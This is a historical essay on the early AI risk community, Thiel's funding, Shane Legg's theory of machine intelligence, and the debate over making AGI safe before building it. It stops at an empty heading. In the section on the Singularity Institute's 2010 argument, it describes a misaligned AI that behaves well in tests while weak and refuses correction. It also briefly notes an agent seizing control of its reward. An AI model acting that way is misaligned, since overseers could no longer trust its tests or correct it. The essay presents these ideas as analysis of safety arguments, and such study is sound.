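# The early AI risk community and the founding of DeepMind

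## The people and institutions involved before 2010

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. It aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. For about a decade before DeepMind was founded, a small network of writers, philosophers and programmers had been warning that such AI might cause human extinction. DeepMind had several links to this network. Legg had written about the danger himself, and the founders reached their first large investor, Peter Thiel, through the yearly conference of the Singularity Institute, the network's main organisation. Some critics have since concluded that the people most afraid of a race to build AGI helped to start it.

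### AGI and the fear of it

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book on attempts to do this and asked his friends for a better title than "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, but according to TIME, Legg arrived at it independently. The exact threshold for AGI has never been clear. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the scale Legg now uses, in which "minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform and "full AGI" covers the whole human range, up to creating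 new scientific theories and symphonies.

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who worried about AGI in the 2000s worried mostly that it would lead to superintelligence. An AGI as good as its makers at designing AI might design a better version of itself, which might then do the same again, in a process called an "intelligence explosion". If the resulting machine had goals that clashed with human interests, people might be unable to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control of their own affairs. The Singularity Institute's proposed remedy was "Friendly AI", its name for AI designed from the start to be reliably good for humanity.

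Few professional researchers would discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) openly. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled that trying to build a community around the subject had seemed hopeless until about 2002. In 2006 he and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. They paid for it themselves and charged no entry fee. There he discovered that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and some had AGI projects, but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008.

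Goertzel was promoting a field, and he admits that one of his main motives was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects, so he may have overstated the size of its hidden following. His account of the stigma is easier to believe because others remember something similar. One researcher helped organise an early workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Hope or Hype?*, a letter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the deeplearning.ai newsletter, the researcher recalls that AGI was a controversial topic at the time.

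AI researchers took fear of AGI even less seriously than the ambition to build it. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. According to the chairs' report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, and it suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. In a later set of lecture slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He added that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception had begun to work.

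Researchers who thought AGI was worth attempting had some reason to keep quiet. Those who also thought it might kill everyone, as Legg did, had few colleagues to talk to.

### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

The organisation that did most to spread the warning was founded to hasten the arrival of machines smarter than humans, according to its own history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer then aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins; *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The "singularity" in the name is the moment when such machines come into being and forecasting breaks down. The organisation has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

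In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI's chief executive explained that the founders had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. On that assumption, they had little to fear from a superintelligence and much to lose by waiting for one, so they were in a hurry to build it. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a machine good, decided that the assumption was false, and turned the institute towards what it called the Friendly AI problem. The update dates this change to around 2003.

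Yudkowsky (2008) describes a more gradual change in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had noticed by 2001 that friendliness was a problem, but he kept going at full speed because he did not really believe that the future could go wrong. In late 2002, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and worked out what they would have done if anyone had built them. He concluded that they would have been fatal and that he had to stop. He resolved to say "I'm not ready" from then on, which he describes as humiliating to admit among AGI researchers, who gave credit for code or at least for a start-up that was about to write some. He was writing six years later and had a lesson to draw, so his account calls for some caution, but its dates match the institute's and it does not flatter him much.

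The institute did not turn against AGI. Yudkowsky still meant to build it once he knew how to make it safe, and he continued to describe the subject as the most important in the world. Outsiders could easily miss the change. A short biography of Thiel at Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, lists the Singularity Institute among the causes he backed and says it "promotes the development of artificial intelligence". The biography also mentions the Seasteading Institute, which dates from 2008, so it was written some five years after the change of aim.

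### LessWrong and Oxford

From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, at first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 the posts became the foundation of LessWrong, a community blog where readers could publish as well as comment. MIRI describes the writing as part of his effort to build a field. Much of it was not about AI. The plan was roughly that people who learned to reason better would recognize the risk from AI for themselves.

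The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, was a research centre at Oxford University until it closed in 2024. It gave the study of existential risk a university base, which the Singularity Institute lacked. Some of the same people were involved in both. Bostrom spoke at the Singularity Institute's first conference, and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg was on the programme in 2009.

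"The early AI risk community" is a convenient name for the people around these three institutions between roughly 2000 and 2013. It had no membership list or common policy, and many people who attended its events disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything. Claims that "the community" did something for DeepMind are therefore worth tracing to a specific person.

### Thiel's money and the Summit

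Peter Thiel had made his fortune as a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. In February 2006 he offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 to match other donors' gifts, and he joined its advisory board. The next year, the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, credited the challenge to Thiel, though his own share was half of the total. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 in gifts from the Thiel Foundation over the years. Among donors who have since stopped giving, the next largest gave $367,574. The list does not break the total down by year, so the amount given before 2010 cannot be determined from it.

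This was a great deal of money for a small nonprofit, but the institute was one of several unusual causes Thiel supported. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research against ageing. That was more than twice his foundation's total for the institute. The two charities shared donors and volunteers, and according to a joke in the Fight Aging! post, a visitor to a strategy meeting might need a few moments to tell which one was holding it.

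Thiel gave his reasons in *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview held during the institute's 2007 conference and published by Reason. He wanted to support work that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for. He thought its horizon of 20 to 40 years was too long for a company, and that the work was too odd for governments or universities. He considered the institute's staff very clever and their problem important. He was noncommittal about whether a singularity would happen, saying only that the potential existed.

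The Singularity Summit was a conference held every year from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil started it at Stanford University, and it later moved between San Francisco, San Jose and New York. It also drew people who weren't focused on the dangers of AI, with talks on brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine. Many of the speakers were well respected, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig of Google and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who all spoke in 2007.

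The social side mattered at least as much. The 2007 Summit opened with a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Reason's correspondent estimated that there were a hundred guests from the technology world. In 2009 a reporter for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, blogged from the Summit in New York. He had lunch with a British cabin maker, sat through a talk on DNA that he found beside the point, and watched Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who had supervised Legg's doctorate, take questions from the audience. Near the end, Thiel and Yudkowsky sat on a panel together. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel told the audience that once he had found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

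Researchers could also speak freely at Goertzel's AGI conferences, but at the Summit they met people who had money and liked strange ideas. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit and met Thiel through it.

### The three founders

Demis Hassabis, born in London in 1976, was a chess prodigy who designed video games, ran his own games studio and then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), he founded DeepMind believing that AGI was achievable and should be built safely and deliberately.

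Shane Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics and computer science, wrote his doctoral thesis in Switzerland on machine superintelligence, including its dangers. He later led DeepMind's AGI safety team.

Mustafa Suleyman, also a Londoner, left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. He had no research background in AI.

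### Four kinds of link

The claim that the community helped to bring DeepMind about can refer to four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- Someone shaped a founder's beliefs about AGI or its dangers. The best evidence here is dated writing, from before and after the founder met the person or read the work in question.
- Someone made an introduction, for instance between a founder and an investor. Letters or emails from the time would settle it, though often there are only recollections from many years later.
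- Someone gave money. Accounts and company filings are better evidence for this than anybody's memory.
- Someone extracted a promise about safety, perhaps as a condition of an investment or a sale. What counts then is the wording, and whether anyone could enforce it.

Thiel's financial support for the Singularity Institute, publicly known by September 2007, did not mean that he shared its founder's caution. The founder had sworn off building AGI until he knew it was safe. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. When Reason's correspondent asked Thiel about Joy, he answered that the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". He argued that if decent people held back, worse ones would develop these technologies instead.

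Thiel and the institute differed over how fast AI should be developed, but neither wanted to give it up. His donations do not show this disagreement. They are also a poor guide to his later investment in DeepMind, because Thiel said he gave to causes that no company could profit from, and DeepMind was a company. Nor do they show whether he asked DeepMind's founders for any assurance about safety.

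## Shane Legg's theory of machine intelligence

Shane Legg began working on the mathematics of general intelligence in the mid-1990s, well over a decade before he helped found DeepMind. He finished his doctoral thesis on the subject in June 2008, before he had met Demis Hassabis or Peter Thiel. His papers are therefore good evidence of what he believed about superintelligence and its dangers before anyone in this story could have had a commercial reason to influence him.

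### From Auckland to Lugano

Legg studied at the University of Waikato in New Zealand and then took a master's degree at the University of Auckland. His thesis was on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that later became one of the foundations of his doctorate. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, including Webmind, which Ben Goertzel had founded. Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*, called Webmind a "thinking-machine company" and said it had more than 120 staff.

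Legg had no doctorate or university post when he suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. Goertzel's book, which helped spread the term, came out in 2007 with a long chapter by Marcus Hutter, who was by then supervising Legg's doctorate.

Legg told TIME that he went back to university after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. The book argues that exponential growth in computing power will produce machines as intelligent as humans within a few decades. Legg then made his own forecast of when AGI would arrive, and took it seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA), near Lugano in Switzerland. He gave this account some twenty years later, but older documents are consistent with it. A speaker biography in *machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009), the announcement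 of a talk he gave that year, also dates his move from software to academia to 2003. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), cites Kurzweil for an estimate of the brain's computing capacity.

Legg traces his belief about timing to Kurzweil, but it is less clear where he got the idea that such machines might be dangerous. There is little evidence that it came from Yudkowsky, though he is an obvious candidate. In the thesis, Legg describes Yudkowsky's writing on Friendly AI as other people's work and notes that none of it had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. The acknowledgements name about twenty people but not Yudkowsky.

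Yudkowsky had proposed a way "to quantify the power of a mind" in bits, and Legg challenged him in a blog comment on whether anything with a very high score would really be a powerful mind. In another comment, Legg wrote that very little could stop a superintelligent machine "on a mission". These comments show that Legg read Yudkowsky and had a theory of his own, but they don't show that his concern about such machines came from Yudkowsky.

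Safety was one of several subjects Legg was working on when Despres interviewed him. In the undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, he listed his current projects as cognitive bias in financial markets, learning algorithms and neural networks, and then the safety of advanced AI. His interest in markets suggests the interview dates from around 2008, when he took up a fellowship in finance at Lugano after his doctorate.

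### AIXI

Legg's doctoral work started from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and AIXI in turn builds on Solomonoff induction.

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal reasoner would predict the next item in a sequence without knowing anything about its source. The reasoner considers every computer program that would print the sequence so far and gives each one a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length. It then judges how likely each possible next item is by adding up the weights of the programs that would print it, so the shortest programs that fit the data have the most influence.

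In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) show why this is sensible with an ordinary intelligence test question about which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler. This preference for simple explanations is Occam's razor, which Solomonoff's weights express numerically.

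Solomonoff's reasoner only watches. Its predictions have no effect on what it sees next, which is fine for the movements of the planets but not for a game of chess. In the late 1990s Hutter added choice. AIXI takes turns with an environment: it sends an action, and it gets back an observation and a reward, which is just a number. It tries to collect as much reward as it can. On each turn it does roughly this:

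1. It considers every computable environment that fits everything it has done, seen and received so far.
2. It weights each of these environments by simplicity, as Solomonoff's reasoner does with programs.
3. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring in each environment, and averages the results using the weights.
4. It takes the first step of the best course, sees what happens and starts again.

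Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour converges on the best possible in any environment where a general agent could achieve this. He also proved that no other agent can do as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. In his thesis, Legg called these the strongest results known for a completely general agent. He treated AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligence, though it needs infinite computing power.

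Nobody had found a way to scale AIXI down into something useful, and some of Legg's own results suggested why. He showed that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Even a program that could predict all sequences below some moderate level of complexity would have to be very complex. Beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians would be unable to prove that such a program worked, for reasons connected with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Legg thought there was more hope for programs that predict only sequences a computer can generate in a reasonable time, but characterising those was an open problem.

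In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg also considers artificial evolution and brain simulations, with several pages on the neocortex. In 2009 he was a researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit.

### The universal intelligence measure

If AIXI is the best possible agent, the same mathematics can be used to grade all other agents. This was the idea behind the universal intelligence measure, which Legg and Hutter published in several versions from 2005.

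They began by collecting about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they used the same exchange of actions, observations and rewards as in AIXI. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and whoever tosses them are the environment. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

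The measure itself is a single formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. A computer program can supply the rule, and so can a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward in response.
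- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment over all time. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that Legg and Hutter assume has been fixed in advance. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
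- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means that one adds up the results for every environment in a set called E, which contains all computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In a made-up example with only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a more complex one with K = 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The real sum has infinitely many terms.

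| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 |

Agent A's total is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and agent B's is 0.5/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.094. A has the higher total even though B has the higher plain average, 0.75 to 0.55, because the second environment is two bits more complex and so counts for only a quarter as much as the first. A would have won even with a score of zero in the second environment, since 0.9/8 is about 0.113.

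An agent therefore can't earn a high score by excelling at one complicated task. In his thesis, Legg compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a trivial program that can only learn to predict an endless run of zeros or an endless run of ones. The trivial program ranks higher because those sequences are so simple that they carry far more weight than chess. Legg admits that this is counter-intuitive, and concludes from it that AI researchers had in one sense gone backwards by building ever more specialised systems.

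The ranking looks more natural for agents that are at least somewhat general. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards does better, and one that also remembers its previous actions does better still. An agent that can give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn ranks above all of these. AIXI gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They thought people might even do worse than some machine learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

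### Objections to the measure

According to Legg and Hutter, the most common reaction to their definition of intelligence was that it was obviously wrong, though nobody who said this could explain why. One of the two once chased such a critic out of a conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation. The second most common reaction was that the definition was obviously right and everybody already knew it.

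One of the better objections is that K is uncomputable. No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber listed this as one of the measure's two major limitations in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011). They were not hostile critics. Jürgen Schmidhuber had sat on Legg's thesis committee, and Tom Schaul had read drafts of the thesis.

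Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can check this in full, so in practice mathematicians test for particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could build a regular sequence that passed. Similarly, one could keep the definition of intelligence and approximate it, for instance with a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time. This seems right, but it leaves open how good any particular approximation is.

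The dependence on a reference machine is harder to dismiss. The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that any reference machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so ten bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy case above, if another reference machine gave the first environment K = 5 and the second K = 3, agent B would outscore agent A by 0.141 to 0.053.

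Legg accepted in his thesis that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, and that nobody had an elegant solution. He suggested allowing only very simple reference machines, and expected that the choice among them would hardly affect highly capable agents. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested to him that an agent should keep its memory from one test environment to the next, so that it could adapt to whichever machine the examiner had picked.

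Some critics reject the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decision-making across many environments, but finds no merit in using Occam's razor to motivate the definition. Legg and Hutter's defence is that intelligence tests already reward people for applying the razor, and that an intelligent choice can turn out badly. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer. The story illustrates their second point, but it does not show that the world is more likely to be simple, which the weights assume.

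Other objections concern what goes on inside the agent. A machine might score highly by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table, or without understanding or being conscious of anything. Legg and Hutter say they do not care, because they wanted to know how well a machine works. Consciousness matters to them only if it measurably affects performance.

They were similarly uninterested in what the agent's goals should be. In their framework, the environment provides the reward and the agent pursues it. They note that an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum for ever, and compare this to a person taking drugs. They avoid the problem by making the reward part of the environment. This is reasonable in a definition, but it means that a high score doesn't indicate whether the agent would be safe.

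### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg kept working on the measure after DeepMind was founded, and gave a talk on it at the 2010 Singularity Summit. In 2011 he and Joel Veness, of the University of Alberta, turned it into a test that a computer could run. Legg listed DeepMind Technologies as his affiliation on their paper, although a Swiss research grant had supported the work.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness called their test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. To avoid calculating K, they generate programs at random and use each one as an environment. A random process produces a given short program more often than a given long one, so simple environments turn up more often and need no further weighting. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

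They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, so that environments would not always be predictable. Since some programs never stop, they limited each to 1,000 steps of computation per turn and threw out those that ran over. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. They also ran each program twice, reversing the rewards the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

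They tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest agent. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers had expected. The random agent came last, and an agent that tracked only the average reward from each action came fifth. Three learning algorithms ranked above them in order of sophistication, the best of which Legg and Hutter had designed. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures, came first. It lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because its more elaborate model of the world took longer to learn.

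In a second experiment, they varied the power of MC-AIXI. Its score rose consistently as they let it do more planning. Larger models of its environment seemed to stop helping after a certain point, though the results were too noisy to be sure.

This was a decent first result for a definition that critics had considered unusable. Still, the evidence that the test works is that it ranked the agents in the order its designers already expected. All six agents were fairly simple programs, and no humans took part. The experiment also did little to settle the argument about reference machines. The rankings held under small changes to BF, such as a different number of symbols, but Legg and Veness tried no other language, though they found it somewhat reassuring that the first one they tried had worked.

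### What the thesis says about danger

Legg's thesis is nearly all mathematics, though it has a reputation as an early warning about AI. The main passages on danger are in the final section, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", which is about two pages long.

Elsewhere in the final chapter, Legg argues only that nobody can rule out superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future. He points out that the human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a room and use 10 megawatts. The wires on a microchip carry signals about four million times faster than nerve fibres. He thinks it would be odd if the brain were the most intelligent machine possible, since other machines already outdo the strongest and fastest animals.

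Legg then quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an intelligence explosion and described the first "ultraintelligent machine" as the last invention that people would need to make. According to Gizmodo, people who quote this passage almost always leave out the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Legg also leaves it out, even though his section is about danger.

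Legg briefly warns that machine intelligence could bring about "some kind of a nightmare scenario", though it could also bring great wealth if people used it "constructively and safely". He does not describe the nightmare, except to say that it is a staple of science fiction. He quotes Lord Acton on the corrupting effects of power, but finds him a bit too pessimistic about human nature and says that power amplifies whatever intentions its holder has. He writes that if there is ever to be "something approaching absolute power", a superintelligent machine would come close, because, by his definition of intelligence, it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments.

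Legg concludes that people should start thinking about the problem early. He argues that moral ideas change slowly, and that societies took centuries to debate even racial and sexual equality. If researchers wait until intelligent machines are obviously close, they will have no time to work out the consequences. He hopes that with careful preparation they might avoid disaster and bring about an age of great prosperity.

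The chapter gives no probability of disaster and never mentions human extinction. Nor does it explain how a machine might come to have harmful goals, which was the centre of Yudkowsky's argument. Later summaries credit Legg with more than this. *Superintelligence FAQ* turns the remark about absolute power into a flat prediction and attributes it to interviews. A web summary of the thesis, also called *Machine Super Intelligence*, says that Legg explains why alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, is the hardest problem humanity will ever face. The chapter contains no such argument. Legg made stronger statements about the risk later, in interviews.

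The thesis, dated June 2008, is more informative about Legg's ties to the early AI risk community. He calls the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on the safe development of powerful AI. He lists speakers from its 2007 conference, including Thiel, as a sign that serious people had begun to pay attention, and mentions Bostrom as someone who had written and spoken about the dangers. He also reports that the institute included Hutter's work among its recommended core readings, and that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was studying whether the theory of AIXI, which Legg himself worked on, could help in research on the safety of intelligent machines.

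Legg also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence when he completed his doctorate, according to the 2009 speaker biography in *machine super intelligence 31st october*. Later accounts sometimes drop the word "Canadian", which makes it sound as though the prize came directly from Yudkowsky's organisation in California. The prize rewarded work that Legg had already finished. The Swiss National Science Foundation had funded the research itself, and Legg thanked it in his acknowledgements for supporting the kind of speculative work that many agencies would not fund.

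## Whether to make AI safe before building it

Legg praised the Singularity Institute in his June 2008 thesis, but in August 2009 he wrote in a blog post, "Funding safe AGI", that its plan was almost certain to fail. He still took the danger seriously, and that October he ended a talk with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, thought the scenario deserved a lot of attention. Legg disagreed with the institute about when to do the safety work. The institute wanted to know how to make an AGI safe before anyone built one, while Legg wanted to start building and leave most of the safety work until there was a design.

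### The institute's argument

In a short paper for the institute, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave its reasons for putting safety first. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine does not have to hate people in order to kill them. It may simply have other uses for the energy and materials that they need to survive.
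2. A machine with the wrong goals may behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise destroy it. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals.
3. Once machines can do AI research as well as people, they may become superintelligent faster than anyone can develop safety measures.
4. Safety depends on what the machine wants. Engineers cannot supply it by adding an "extra conscience module" to a machine that would prefer to do something else.

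On this view, the makers have to choose the right goals at the start and build a machine that will keep them. An AI that improves itself might make a million changes to its own code, and none of them can be allowed to go catastrophically wrong.

Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought that most machines would try to keep their goals. They compared such a machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. This is reassuring if the machine's goals are good, but a machine with bad goals would have the same reason to refuse correction. That is probably the best argument that repairs would come too late.

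The claim about speed is weaker. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate and that progress might slow once the easiest gains were used up. They expected fast improvement partly because, by the time the software existed, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of an AI at high speed. They also thought humans were possibly the "dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization", which would leave a lot of room for greater intelligence.

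They asked for strong guarantees about what an AI was trying to do, not for proof that its actions would turn out well. Inspecting Deep Blue could not have established that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it might have shown that the program was looking for winning positions and not losing ones. They also accepted that the risks would become easier to reduce as advanced AI came closer, which is half of Legg's argument.

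### Legg's alternative

Legg wrote that, from the outside, the institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. He called this "betting on one horse". He proposed instead a parent organisation, rather like a venture capital firm for AGI, that would back several promising teams, drop any that stalled and take on new ones with new ideas. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

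In a written interview in 2011, Legg was asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI. He answered that there was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work. He said some theoretical questions were worth tackling in advance, but any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

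His plan rests on four assumptions, not all of which he spelled out:

- Nobody knows which design will work, so a single project will probably fail.
- Researchers can't do much to make a design safe until they know roughly what the design is.
- There will be a period when a team is recognisably close to AGI but its system is not yet dangerous.
- Whoever oversees the teams can make the leading one spend that period on safety.

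In 2009 it was reasonable to say that nobody knew which AI design would work. It is less clear that safety research had to wait until someone did. Researchers might in principle study a whole family of designs before building any, and then build only those they found to be safe.

The dispute depends mostly on whether there would be a safe period near the end of AGI development. Legg gave a reason to expect one in the 2011 interview. He thought that the people who understood a human-level AGI would probably scale it up to something significantly superhuman themselves, and that the machine would start improving itself only later. But he added that nobody knew whether this self-improvement would be very fast or impossible. If it is fast, a parent organisation that waits for signs of serious progress may have very little time left.

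Another difficulty with Legg's plan is that the teams the parent dropped would have learned something about building AGI at the parent's expense, and could then look for another investor who cared less about safety.

### How far DeepMind followed the plan

DeepMind, founded the year after the post, was a single company rather than the parent organisation Legg had described. In his metaphor, it was one of the horses. The parent could move money from a stalled team to one that was doing better, and it was supposed to be able to turn the leading team towards safety. DeepMind's founders could close a project, but they could hardly drop DeepMind itself, and they had no power over a rival that pulled ahead.

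DeepMind's order of work was much closer to what Legg had proposed. The company set out to build AGI without waiting for a provably safe design, and it had a safety team, which Legg came to lead. Legg had also wanted several competing teams, in case any one of them was wrong. Counting DeepMind's own research groups as those teams seems generous, because groups that answer to the same founders, and from 2014 to the same owner, are likely to share some mistakes.

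### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel thought the institute had greatly overstated the danger. The institute had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute for a time. He was still one of its advisers in October 2010, when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on his blog. People influenced by the institute had filled the comments on an earlier post about his work, and some hoped the work would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

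The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but couldn't find a clear argument for this. He put one together from what he had heard and read.

| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. | Reasonably plausible, though greater intelligence might bring a greater sense of connection with other beings. |
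| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose its respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed over time and already take many forms. |
| Above a certain level, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people will have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and the path to that level should be fairly gradual. |
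| Such an explosion will probably be fatal unless the AGI was provably friendly at the start. | Nobody can say yet. Experiments with early AGIs should help. |

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises, and that AGI might in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he found no argument that this was likely. He said that Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil did not accept the Scary Idea either. If he was right about Bostrom and Hanson, the institute's position was a minority view even among the people closest to the institute.

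Goertzel's doubts about proving an AI safe are more persuasive than his doubts about the danger. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions hold, and physicists may one day revise the ones about physics. No one knew how to turn an everyday notion like "safety" into a goal precise enough to prove things about. He also suspected that any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

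Goertzel wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. Once there was a decent theory, humanity could decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. This plan is close to Legg's order of work and has a similar weakness, because it requires somebody to be able to stop when the theory calls for it. Goertzel wrote in the same post that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily.

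### The 2013 conversation

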